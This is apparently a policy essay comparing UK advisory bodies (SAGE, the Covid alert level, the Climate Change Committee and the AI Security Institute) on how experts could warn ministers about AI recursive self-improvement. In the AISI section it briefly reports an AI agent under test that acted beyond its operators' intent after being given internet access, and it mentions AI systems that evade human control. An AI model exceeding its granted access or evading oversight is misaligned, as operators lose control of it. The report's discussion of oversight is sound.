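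Publishing the minutes had made ministers answer for refusing the advice, but it did not protect the modellers from criticism once ministers used their work to justify a lockdown. An institute that warns about recursive self-improvement could face the same problem. It might tell ministers what could happen if AI companies continued without new safeguards. If ministers then imposed safeguards and no disaster followed, critics could say the institute had been wrong. The institute would be easier to defend if it had published its assumptions with the warning and ministers had repeated them whenever they cited it.

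## The Covid alert level, a formal declaration by chief medical officers

SAGE only advised, but from May 2020 the UK also had a public alert level showing the danger from Covid, and the chief medical officers of its four nations announced changes to it in their own names. These announcements were the closest thing to a formal declaration in Britain's pandemic response. Boris Johnson initially said the level would determine restrictions, but three weeks later ministers eased them although the chief medical officers had refused to lower the level.

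### The five levels and who set them

Johnson announced the scale on 10 May 2020, and the UK Government's *Our plan to rebuild* defined the levels the next day. A slide at that day's press conference paired each level with an action (UK Government, 2020).

| Level | State of the epidemic | Action on the slide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | As level 4, with a material risk of health services being overwhelmed | Stricter distancing than in early May 2020 |
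| 4 | In general circulation, with transmission high or rising exponentially | The restrictions already in force |
| 3 | In general circulation | Gradual relaxation |
| 2 | Present, with few cases and low transmission | Little or no distancing; more testing and tracing |
| 1 | Not known to be present in the UK | Routine international monitoring |

Johnson said in the *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) that the UK had been at level 4 since the lockdown began on 23 March and that the alert level would "determine the level of social distancing measures in place". The recovery plan likewise required the easing planned for 1 June to be "warranted by the current alert level".

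The plan was inconsistent about who would choose the level. One passage had the new Joint Biosecurity Centre set it, but another had the centre advise the chief medical officers, who would then advise ministers. The centre's draft paper for SAGE, *COVID-19 Alert level change criteria* (2020), proposed that the chief medical officers decide until the end of August and that the centre then become the "single authoritative advice". That handover never happened, and the chief medical officers were still announcing changes two years later.

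Even then, the chief medical officers' statements usually "recommended" a level. When they lowered it to 2 on 31 August 2022, ministers had "accepted the advice", according to *COVID alert level reduced to two* (2022). Formally, the alert level was therefore advice too. But the chief medical officers published their conclusion straight away, and the level did not change in May 2020 when Johnson wanted it lower and they disagreed.

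### Quick to raise and slow to lower

The centre's draft criteria made it easier to raise the level than to lower it. More than 20,000 confirmed infections a day would be enough to move from level 3 to level 4, and officials could move at a lower number if other signs were bad enough. To return to level 3, they would need an estimate of fewer than 10,000 new infections a day, and would also consider whether contact tracers could cope and whether cases, admissions and deaths had been falling for four weeks.

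The centre gave two reasons for this. An outbreak could grow within days, while a fall in infections took weeks to confirm. People might also relax when they heard the level had dropped, and infections would rise again.

The draft left out what government should do at each level. In a companion paper, *COVID-19 ALERT LEVEL and public behaviour changes* (2020), the centre asked SAGE how closely to tie the levels publicly to restrictions, as New Zealand did. According to *SAGE 39 minutes* (2020), SAGE replied on 28 May that it wanted the levels linked to restrictions and set by people independent of policymakers.

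These two aims conflict. If a level automatically brings in restrictions, whoever sets the level is deciding policy, which SAGE's principle reserves for ministers. New Zealand avoided the conflict because its Cabinet chose the level. Its former health chief, Sir Ashley Bloomfield, told RNZ (2025) that the system had been an outstanding way to communicate with the public, who learned what to do at each level. In the UK, experts chose the level, so ministers could keep control of restrictions only if the level did not automatically determine them. Tying restrictions to the level was also difficult because the whole country had one level, while each of the four governments made its own rules.

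### The easing of 1 June 2020

On 27 May Johnson told a committee of MPs that he hoped to move to level 3 the next day, but the level stayed at 4. All four chief medical officers had opposed the change, according to sources in three governments quoted in the BBC's *UK's chief medical officers dashed PM's 'hopes' to lower Covid alert*. The evidence supported them. SAGE estimated that day, with wide uncertainty, about 10,000 new infections daily, so the country was at best on the edge of the draft threshold. SAGE also thought there was very little room for manoeuvre until the test and trace system was working properly.

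On 1 June the government went ahead anyway, reopening primary schools to some pupils and allowing outdoor markets. Ministers said the country was "transitioning" to level 3, though the scale had no transitional stage. On 2 June, Downing Street said the level was "ultimately for the chief medical officers", according to The Independent's *Coronavirus*. Johnson's spokesman denied that the easing had gone against Whitty's judgement and said it rested on the government's five tests, which included NHS capacity and falling infections. But the recovery plan had required both the tests and the alert level to justify the change.

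The declaration therefore did not bind ministers, but it let the public see that they had eased the rules even though the experts had kept the level at 4. Journalists asked Downing Street about this the next day, and several SAGE participants said publicly that the easing was premature. The criticism fell on ministers, and The Independent predicted that the episode would strengthen claims that the advisers were having to restrain the government.

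### The move to level 3 in June

The chief medical officers lowered the level to 3 on Friday 19 June, citing a steady fall in cases in all four nations, as PoliticsHome reported. This time some scientists blamed both Johnson and the chief medical officers. *Experts say PM ignored their advice when lowering coronavirus alert level* (Lo, 2020), an article on a left-wing website, quotes Susan Michie, who also belonged to Independent SAGE. She treated the decision as Johnson's and suggested it rested on "non-independent science advice following pre-determined policy".

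She offered no proof that ministers had pressed for the change, and the same chief medical officers had resisted them three weeks earlier. But her doubts about independence had some basis, because the centre was part of the health department and the chief medical officers were senior government officials. Northern Ireland's, Sir Michael McBride, also had policy and operational responsibilities in its health department. He told the Inquiry that this was almost like trying to "wear two hats", though he maintained that his professional advice was independent. Hallett found it hard to see how he could separate the roles, and her first recommendation was to make the post purely advisory. An expert who makes a declaration is more exposed to this suspicion than one who contributes to SAGE's minutes, because the declaration carries the expert's name.

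The government's other measures of progress added to the confusion. The Tony Blair Institute's *Reset* counted three "phases", three "steps", five tests and five alert levels, and complained that they overlapped and had no explicit link to lifting particular restrictions. It argued that this made it seem that something other than risk was setting the pace.

### Level 4 again, from 21 September

On 21 September the chief medical officers raised the level to 4 because cases were rising rapidly and probably exponentially, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Update from the UK Chief Medical Officers on the COVID-19 alert level* (2020). They acted on the trend, as the May draft allowed, when confirmed cases were averaging about 3,600 a day, far below the draft's figure of 20,000.

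The next day Johnson announced the 10 p.m. closing time for pubs and advice to work from home, much weaker measures than the short lockdown on SAGE's list. In May, when the alert level was also 4, the government had kept most of a national lockdown in place. In their *Joint statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) of 25 September, the four governments cited the new level as a reason to act, but said they would also minimise the effect on the economy and society.

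The level stayed at 4 when England went into lockdown on 5 November and after the lockdown ended, so by then it no longer determined the restrictions. The BBC later described the alert system as "separate and independent" from government decisions on restrictions, the opposite of what Johnson had promised in May 2020.

When critics attacked the government in October, they cited SAGE's minutes, which listed measures that ministers had declined. They could not have made the same case from the alert level, because almost any tightening was compatible with level 4. A declaration that describes a danger without specifying a response keeps experts out of policy, but makes it harder to show that ministers did too little.

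### Level 5 on 4 January 2021

The chief medical officers and NHS England's medical director recommended level 5 on 4 January 2021, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *COVID-19 alert level* (2021). Johnson announced a third lockdown for England that evening. Whitty wrote later that week that this was the first use of level 5, and that without further action health services were at material risk of being overwhelmed within 21 days.

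The declaration and the lockdown matched this time, and the two announcements came within hours of each other. That timing does not show that one caused the other, because ministers were looking at the same hospital figures as the chief medical officers. The officers also ran little risk of being accused of a false alarm, since the new variant was already spreading quickly and hospitals were under severe pressure. The declaration gave ministers strong support for a lockdown, but it did not settle whether they should have ordered one earlier.

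Level 5 was also a late warning by design. In its draft, the centre put the delay between infection and hospital admission at 7 to 14 days, so even if a lockdown cut infections immediately, hospitals could keep filling for one or two of the three remaining weeks. Under the later criteria, reproduced in the West Bridgford Wire's *UK Covid Alert levels explained*, the move to level 5 should in principle leave enough time for urgent national measures, but the 21-day test remained.

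The chief medical officers lowered the level to 4 on 25 February. Officials later rewrote the definition of level 4 to require substantial or rising pressure on health services as well as high transmission. That was sensible once vaccines had weakened the link between infections and serious illness, but it meant that level 4 in 2022 meant something different from level 4 in 2020. The UK Health Security Agency's *UK COVID-19 alert level methodology* (2021) records that the government suspended the system on 29 March 2023. An AI institute with a numbered scale would probably also have to revise its definitions as tests became outdated, and each revision could look like an attempt to avoid declaring the next level.

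### The WHO emergency and the terrorism threat level

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a more formal procedure. Its Director-General can declare an international public health emergency after consulting a committee of outside experts. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided over whether the new coronavirus qualified. It could only advise for or against a declaration, because the rules at the time included no intermediate warning. The committee met again on 30 January, and the Director-General declared the emergency that day.

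That day the UK's chief medical officers raised the risk to the country from low to moderate, according to the FCA's *BI insurance test case agreed facts 1*, a chronology the financial regulator used in a court case. They explained that the risk to individuals had not changed but that government should plan for all eventualities. Neither announcement obliged ministers to take any particular action. Disagreement within the WHO committee delayed the WHO's declaration by about a week, but Hallett thought the UK's governments then lost the whole of February.

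The UK's terrorism threat level is a closer model for the Covid scale. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a body of officials based at the domestic security service MI5, sets the level independently of ministers. The five levels, from low to critical, describe how likely an attack is. Ministers and the police decide how to respond, and nobody expects particular businesses to close at a given level.

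Experts quoted by the BBC doubted that this model would work for a pandemic, because government decisions strongly affect how fast a virus spreads. If ministers reopen schools and infections rise, a higher alert level looks like criticism of their policy. A warning about an AI milestone could also look like criticism if ministers had recently chosen not to regulate the companies concerned. As with the terrorism level, much of the evidence might be secret, and the public would have to trust the people who had seen it.

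### When a warning is worth giving

The cost-loss rule, which comes from the study of weather forecasts, gives a simple test for when to act on uncertain evidence. Suppose that precautions cost *C* whether or not the harm would have happened, and that they prevent a loss of *L* if it would have. If the probability of harm is *p*, doing nothing has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Precautions are therefore worthwhile when

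*p* > *C* / *L*.

With a cost of 1 and a loss of 20, the threshold is 5%. Warnings given at just over 5% would be worth giving even though about 19 in 20 would be false alarms.

The people who decide whether to warn may face different incentives. Suppose they get blame *a* for a false alarm and *b* for a miss. Their expected blame is (1 − *p*) × *a* if they warn and *p* × *b* if they stay silent. If they want only to minimise blame, they will warn when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*).

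The table applies this to the same example. It assumes that new evidence doubles the odds of harm every week, starting from a probability of 5%.

| Blame for a false alarm compared with a miss | Probability at which they warn | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One nineteenth as much | 5% | None |
| The same | 50% | About 4 weeks |
| Twice as much | 67% | About 5 weeks |

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that when a miss does far more damage than a false alarm, experts who are blamed equally for both will wait much too long to warn. Experts who are blamed more for false alarms will wait even longer.

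In June 2020, critics accused the chief medical officers of lowering the Covid alert level too soon, and that criticism encouraged caution. After the November lockdown, newspapers blamed modellers for scenarios that had not happened, even though the lockdown was meant to prevent them. Experts may therefore be blamed for more false alarms than they raise.

False alarms do cause harm, which the simple rule leaves out. People may ignore the next warning, and they would soon lose confidence in a scale that moved up and down every week. The rule also treats the warning and the response as one decision, although ministers can choose a milder response than the experts expect.

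A scale can reduce these problems if its lower levels call only for cheap precautions. If preparing costs 0.2 instead of 1 and prevents a loss of 10 instead of 20, the threshold falls from 5% to 2%. The chief medical officers' warning of 30 January 2020, for example, asked governments to plan but did not ask the public to do anything. An institute watching for AI that can do AI research could similarly declare an early level while the evidence was still weak, if ministers had already agreed what preparations it would trigger.

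## The Climate Change Committee, whose advice ministers must answer

Ministers could go against SAGE's advice or the Covid alert level without giving a reason. The Climate Change Committee, which advises the UK's governments on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, also has no power to make decisions, but by law it must publish its main advice, and ministers must reply to its yearly reports in Parliament. It is the oldest body of its kind, and more than 40 countries now have a similar one, according to the Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies*.

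### What the law requires

The *Climate Change Act 2008* gives the Secretary of State, in practice the energy secretary, a duty to bring the UK's net emissions in 2050 at least 100% below their 1990 level. On the way there, the minister sets carbon budgets, which are legal limits on total emissions over five years. Each budget goes through the same steps:

1. The Committee advises the minister on the level, with reasons, at least six months before the deadline for setting the budget. It must publish the advice as soon as reasonably practicable.
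2. The minister takes the advice into account and lays a draft order before Parliament. A minister who chooses a different level must publish the reasons.
3. Both Houses of Parliament vote on the order. The deadline for setting the budget is 30 June in the twelfth year before the period begins.
4. The minister reports to Parliament on the policies for meeting the budget.
5. Each year, usually by 30 June, the Committee tells Parliament how much progress the country has made and whether it is likely to meet its budgets. The minister must lay a reply before Parliament by 15 October.
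6. After the five years, the minister publishes the final figures. If the country has exceeded the budget, the minister must explain why and propose ways to make up for the excess.

The Committee can therefore warn in its own name that the country will probably miss a carbon budget, but the formal finding that the country has missed one is based on the minister's figures.

The Act also lists what both the Committee and the minister must consider, including climate science, the economy, public spending, fuel poverty and energy supplies. SAGE had no mandate to weigh economic costs, so ministers could accept its science and still reject its advice on economic grounds. Because the Committee must consider costs, a minister who rejects its advice as too expensive has to disagree with its judgment of them.

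### Who the members are and what protects them

Under *The Committee on Climate Change*, a schedule to the Act, the UK and devolved governments jointly appoint a chair and five to eight other members. The governments must consider whether the committee as a whole has experience in fields such as climate science, economic forecasting, business competitiveness and energy supply. Saxbam's *New appointments to the Climate Change Committee* reports that ministers recently chose three people for five-year terms, including Laura Díaz Anadón, a professor of climate change policy at Cambridge.

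Ministers fund the Committee through grants, to which they can attach conditions, and they can remove a member they consider unfit. They can tell the Committee how to carry out its work, but the *Climate Change Act 2008* forbids them to direct the content of any advice or report.

SAGE had no basis in statute and no deadline for publishing its advice, and ministers had no duty to answer it. Officials decided when the public could read SAGE's minutes, whereas the Committee must by law publish its own. The Committee may still withhold anything it could refuse to release under freedom of information law. This exception would matter more for warnings about AI milestones than for national emissions figures.

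### The seventh carbon budget

On 26 February 2025, ten months before it had to, the Committee published its advice on the seventh carbon budget, which covers 2038 to 2042. It recommended cutting emissions to 87% below 1990 levels by 2040, as reported in Carbon Brief's *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help ‘cut household costs by £1,400’* (2025). The budget would limit emissions over the five years to 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect. That is an average of 107 million tonnes a year, about 45% less than under the sixth budget.

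MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee opened an inquiry in September 2025 and reported on 4 March 2026, according to the committee's inquiry page, *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2025). They recommended the same level. On 2 June the energy secretary, Miliband (2026), laid a draft order for exactly 535 million tonnes.

Conservative peers tried and failed to add statements of regret to the Lords' approval on 23 June, according to ekavc's timeline in *Thinking through the UK's seventh carbon budget*. The Climate Change Committee's *Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law* records that Parliament passed the budget the next day. This was six days before the legal deadline and 16 months after the Committee's advice.

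The *Climate Change Act 2008* makes accepting the Committee's advice the easier choice, because ministers must publish reasons only if they set a different level. Miliband accepted the advised level, so he did not have to. A minister could also point to the Committee if the budget later proved too expensive, much as ministers pointed to SAGE. But Miliband had to propose the budget in his own name and win votes in both Houses, so nobody could reasonably think the Committee had set it.

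The day Parliament passed the budget, the Committee laid its next yearly report, *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). According to the notice for the Environmental Audit Committee's 9 September hearing, *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026), the report found that the government was not moving fast enough and needed a more ambitious electrification plan. By the time of the hearing, the country had a new Prime Minister, whose government inherited the duty to reply to the report by 15 October.

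### A refusal in writing

Ministers accept the Committee's policy recommendations much less readily than its budget levels. In its 2025 progress report, the Committee asked the government to reinstate regulations so that all heating systems installed after 2035 would be low-carbon, which would in effect end the installation of new gas boilers. The *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025) answers each recommendation in a table. On heating, ministers wrote that "placing restrictions on consumers is not the focus of this government's efforts". They preferred to make the switch more attractive, for example through grants of up to £7,500 for heat pumps.

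Ministers refused in this reply because they did not want to restrict what people could buy, which is a political reason that voters can judge. They did not dispute the Committee's evidence. They also said that low-carbon systems should make up "the vast majority" of new installations from 2035 and described this as in line with the Committee's recommendation. Readers can see from the table that the Committee had asked for all new installations to be low-carbon. By contrast, after ministers refused SAGE's advice in September 2020, its advisers often had to guess at the reasons.

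In the same reply, ministers refused the Committee's request to draft policies for meeting the seventh budget before Parliament voted on its level. They pointed instead to their plan for earlier budgets, published that day, and promised an assessment of costs and benefits before the vote and a delivery plan for the seventh budget after it. Dunne (2024), in *How should Parliament handle the Seventh Carbon Budget*, had already noted wide criticism of Parliament's role in approving budgets, including from the Prime Minister of the day. In June 2026 the government accepted the MPs' recommendation on the level but rejected or deferred several of their requests about delivery planning, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). Ministers had to state their position, but neither the Committee nor the MPs could make them change it.

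### Empty and late replies

Ministers can satisfy the duty to reply without saying much. The Committee's top priority in 2025 was cheaper electricity, and it recommended removing levies and other policy costs from electricity bills. Ministers agreed that the gap between electricity and gas prices was a problem, then wrote, "We will set out our plans in due course." They neither accepted nor rejected the removal of levies. The Committee also asked them to confirm that hydrogen would have no role in home heating. They conceded that any role would probably be limited, but promised only to consult on it, again "in due course."

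Replies can also be late. In 2019 ministers replied on 15 October, the last day allowed, according to Hansard (2019). But their reply to the 2022 report, the UK Government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee’s (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 recommendations* (2023), is dated 30 March 2023. They published the 2023 reply on 26 October and the 2025 reply on 29 October. Ministers can extend the deadline by order, so a later date does not necessarily mean that they broke the law. The section of the Act that requires a reply sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

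Harriet Dudley and three colleagues found that the government accepted 23% of the Committee's recommendations in its replies between 2009 and 2020, and only 2% in full, the Tyndall Centre reports. Recommendations on cutting emissions were over four times more likely to be accepted if they covered more than one policy area. Those on adapting to climate change were nearly five times more likely to be accepted if they were repeated, and repetition was the only significant predictor. Accepted recommendations also tended to be short and clear, and to ask a named recipient for a single action.

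These figures show that ministers who must answer advice remain free to reject most of it. They do not show how much the Committee changed policy, because a government can accept a recommendation and do nothing, or reject it and adopt something similar later. The number of recommendations may also make vague replies easier. Dudley and Lorenzoni counted 700 over the same period, or nearly 60 a year, in *Advising national climate policy makers*. Ministers would find it harder to hide a vague answer to a single warning about AI, especially if the experts asked one named minister to do one thing.

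Ministers do sometimes follow the Committee when they have an easier option. From 2018 to 2022 the UK emitted 391 million tonnes less than its budget of 2,544 million tonnes. The Act let ministers add the surplus to the next budget, which would have made that budget easier to meet. In February 2024, Forster's *Advice on the Third Carbon Budget carry-over* set out the Committee's advice not to use the surplus. In May ministers decided not to use it, according to the UK Government's *UK overachieves another carbon emissions target and rejects rollover*.

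### Whether the Committee makes policy

Some critics think the Committee has too much influence. In December 2021 Annabel Denham of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, wrote that its scope had "expanded enormously" and that it was "acting like an eco-activist NGO". She complained that it had even commented on foreign aid, according to the institute's summary of her article, titled *The Climate Change Committee is no longer just an advisory body* (2021).

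The Committee does recommend policies, and its proposal on boilers would have restricted what millions of households could buy. However, Parliament gave it a broad task. Under the Act, it must advise on which sectors offer the best opportunities for cutting emissions and report on what further progress the country needs. When ministers accepted the seventh budget, the Committee's chair, Nigel Topping, said that "the Government must make its own pathway" (Climate Change Committee, *Response to the Government’s Seventh Carbon Budget target*, 2026). The written refusals support Topping, since ministers would not turn down so much of the Committee's advice if it made policy. Denham's complaint is stronger on budget levels, where ministers must justify any departure from the Committee's number.

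*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examined every mention of the Committee in Parliament from 2008 to 2018. All the major parties used the Committee's analysis, and most politicians who mentioned it were supportive. The paper found little evidence that politicians distorted the Committee's work or used it merely to justify decisions they had already made. The Committee acted mainly as a trusted source of information, though at times it also promoted policies of its own. MPs used its findings to hold ministers to account.

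The study measured the Committee's place in debate, not its effect on emissions, and it ended while the main parties still broadly agreed on climate policy. The Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Zero sum game* (2026), a report by MPs, states that this consensus "has broken down". Criticism like Denham's may now be more common in Parliament than it was during the study period. A new AI body could not count on ten years of cross-party support while it built its reputation.

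### Too slow for an emergency

If the Committee reports on 30 June, ministers have 107 days to reply. That is more than twice the 45 days between SAGE's advice on a short lockdown and the lockdown of November 2020, so a similar duty to reply would not have changed that decision.

The timetable suits climate change because emissions build up over decades and investors need to know the limits years in advance. The Committee can also work faster when necessary, since ministers can ask it for advice and it can publish its own research at any time. But ministers face a deadline only for replying to the progress reports, so they could leave an urgent warning unanswered until the next report.

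Parliament could solve this for AI by setting response deadlines that run from the day the experts give their warning. Ministers might have a few days to state whether they accepted it and what they would do first, and a few weeks to publish a full answer. The first reply would probably lack detail, because officials would have had little time to analyse the options, but it would put the government's initial decision on record while MPs still had time to challenge it.

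## How the AI Security Institute advises ministers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a permanent team of officials inside the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. Unlike the Climate Change Committee, it was not established by an Act of Parliament. Like SAGE, it can only advise, but it produces much of its own evidence by testing AI models that companies choose to share.

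| | SAGE during Covid | AISI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | Temporary, for one emergency | Permanent, since November 2023 |
| Experts | Mostly outside scientists, usually unpaid | Salaried staff, over 100 of them technical |
| Leaders | The Government Chief Scientific Adviser and the Chief Medical Officer for England | Two directors, and a vice-chair who also advises the AI Taskforce |
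| Evidence | Health data and work by university teams | Its own tests, mostly on models that companies share voluntarily |
| Legal duty on ministers to reply | None | None |

### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute in October 2023. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand, and said it would first build the expertise to test AI models. The government had already put £100 million into a taskforce for this work. The founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, called recent advances in AI "impactful, rapid, and unpredictable". SAGE is limited to advice because elected politicians are supposed to make the decisions, whereas AISI was limited to advice at first partly because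 ministers were not ready to regulate.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said its staff were scientists and "not politicians – nor should they be". A statement to the Commons, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would study. None of these examples concerned AI doing AI research.

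AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham's government split that department's work among other departments. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, puts AISI in the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector. On 30 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as AISI's directors, on a page of its website that still named the old department.

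The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the break-up, saying the old department "made sense" because it brought related policies together. The move gives AISI an advantage that Vallance would recognise, because its advice now enters government in the department that runs COBR. But that department also has to persuade the rest of the civil service to use more AI, and a serious warning from AISI could complicate that work.

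AISI's home page describes its funding as "substantial" without giving a figure. In 2026 the government committed £115 million through the Defence Investment Plan, separate from AISI's general budget, to two new programmes. One is on AI and biological threats, and the other is on responding to incidents caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

AISI has a permanent, paid staff, so it does not have to find experts in the first week of a crisis or ask them to work unpaid for two years, as SAGE did. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with attracting leading technical specialists despite paying less than private companies. But its staff are officials, who cannot normally criticise ministers in public. University scientists on SAGE who thought ministers were ignoring the evidence had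 jobs to go back to and more freedom to speak.

### From a test to a minister

The usual process starts when a developer gives AISI access to a model before release. AISI's staff test what the model can do and how easily someone could get around its safeguards. They tell the developer about weaknesses so it can fix them, and use the results to advise the government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that these tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

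In May 2026 AISI published tests measuring the length of hacking tasks that AI models could reliably complete. That length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well above the trend. On 7 September the AI minister cited the result to the Commons as one reason for the government's new security measures (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

About four months had passed since publication. If the length of these tasks doubles every five months, it grows about 1.7 times in four months, so the trend Narayan described implied that models had already moved well beyond the published measurements. Ministers may have had newer results in private, but MPs and the public were relying on old data, as SAGE's modellers had in March 2020.

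SAGE compared the work of several universities before it advised ministers. AISI's findings reach ministers without this step, which saves time but may make an error in AISI's method harder to catch. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. They can check the software and repeat the tests on models they have access to, though not necessarily on an unreleased model that only AISI has seen.

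### Models that companies can withhold

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. At the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, developers agreed to share models voluntarily, but by 2024 MPs were worried about reports that AISI could not get some models before release, according to Computer Weekly.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to ensure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the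 second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The Trump administration dropped the request after 17 days, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October. The same day, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models. The interruption was short, but American companies were releasing new models quickly, so even a short delay could prevent AISI from testing a model before its release.

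SAGE's data often arrived late, but British ministers had authority over most of the bodies that collected it. AISI's evidence depends on the consent of private companies and, as September showed, of a foreign government. That dependence could distort AISI's advice as well as delay it. If a company withholds the model most likely to cause concern, AISI can only report on the others, and ministers may be reassured by the lack of a warning about that model.

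The problem is worse for recursive self-improvement. A company could use a powerful model to speed up its own research for months without releasing it, so testing models shortly before release might miss the change. To detect it, AISI would need to know how much research the company's AI systems were doing and how fast the results were improving. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on companies' internal use and training of models among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework.

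### What the public can read

AISI publishes some of its results, in its Frontier AI Trends Report and in separate studies. In one study, it measured how far "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed models at hacking. Two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The summary on AISI's home page names the two open models but not the closed ones.

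This kind of research shows the public how quickly AI is improving without revealing company secrets or helping criminals misuse a particular model. AISI has good reason to keep such details confidential. It also has reason to be cautious because a company that dislikes what AISI publishes can stop cooperating.

The law requires the Climate Change Committee to publish its advice to ministers, but it does not require AISI to do so. The Joint Biosecurity Centre, also part of a department, had no such duty in 2020 either. The public can therefore read much of AISI's research without knowing what it advised ministers to do about it. An exception was AISI's letter to the Prime Minister in November 2026, which AISI and the Prime Minister's Office (2026) both published the day after it was dated.

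AISI disclosed at least one failure of its own. During its tests in the summer of 2026, an AI agent acted beyond what its operators had intended. Narayan told Parliament that AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, and that after detecting the incident it stopped all relevant work, investigated and published the results. It then tightened internet access and began monitoring evaluations in real time. Like SAGE, AISI had no formal duty to explain its mistakes, so the public has to rely on it choosing to explain any future ones.

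AISI was less responsive to Parliament. In July the Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called, asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and work. On 7 September the committee's chair, Byrne, complained to Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, that AISI had not confirmed the request for almost two months (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). AISI had then proposed a date in the conference recess, when MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne wrote.

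The reorganisation may partly explain the delay, since the government moved AISI that same month. It also made responsibility harder to trace, because Byrne's committee oversees the business department, AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, and Narayan is a minister in both.

### Jade Leung's two roles

On 23 September 2026 the government named Jade Leung Vice-Chair of AISI and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce. The Taskforce, set up in July in a new office serving the Prime Minister and Cabinet, runs the government's overall AI strategy. Its tasks include using AI to increase growth and improve public services. Leung can therefore help shape AISI's warnings and then advise the people deciding how to respond.

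This overlap predates Jade Leung's appointment as Vice-Chair of AISI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she was already both the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and AISI's Chief Technology Officer. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons, and the government said it would appoint a new adviser. The change may have reduced the overlap, because she no longer runs AISI's technical work day to day.

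SAGE's experience is a good argument for combining the roles, because its scientists often had to guess what ministers would accept and how they had used the advice. Someone who knows both AISI's tests and the government's plans can tell the scientists which decisions are coming and tell ministers how reliable a result is.

The head of the Covid-19 Taskforce did some of this, but attended SAGE only as a listener from the policy side and held no senior post on it. Leung's position is closer to that of Northern Ireland's Chief Medical Officer, whose policy and advisory roles Hallett found hard to separate. AISI's tests might suggest that AI has begun to speed up AI research just as the Taskforce is trying to attract AI companies to Britain. If AISI then words its warning cautiously, outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence was weak or the advisers had the strategy in mind, and this doubt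 could arise even if Leung behaved perfectly.

AISI could write down its technical conclusion before anyone discusses policy, and its directors could sign the warning, as they did in November. Leung could then advise the Taskforce on the response without being the author of the finding.

### The measures of October 2026

On 12 October the government announced several measures against AI risks. The most definite was to extend a programme that uses advanced AI to make its own computer systems more secure. Two pilots had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses.

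Most of the rest were plans to examine a problem. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said they would:

- explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules, to protect services such as hospitals from AI systems that evade human control
- look at how organisations should identify and report near misses as well as serious incidents
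- work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)
- support AI verification, which means checking companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

AISI published its own technical priorities that day. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported that the priorities addressed gaps in how developers train and evaluate advanced models.

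Launching the measures, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". The minister told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but this was only a request. Five weeks later, Byrne's committee listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt a system's deployment among its ten gaps.

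Requiring companies to report near misses could give AISI more of the evidence it lacks, because they would have to reveal some problems that they can now keep private. But an AI system that steadily improves the next one might cause no incident to report. The committee also found that Britain had not defined which risks were unacceptable or set thresholds for them. AISI can report that AI is doing more research, but ministers have not said how much would require them to act.

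### Would SAGE meet in an AI emergency?

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser could call a precautionary meeting of SAGE even before COBR met. SAGE's secretariat, the Government Office for Science, also has some experience with AI. In July 2026 it produced five scenarios for the future of AI, which policymakers can use to test their plans (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*).

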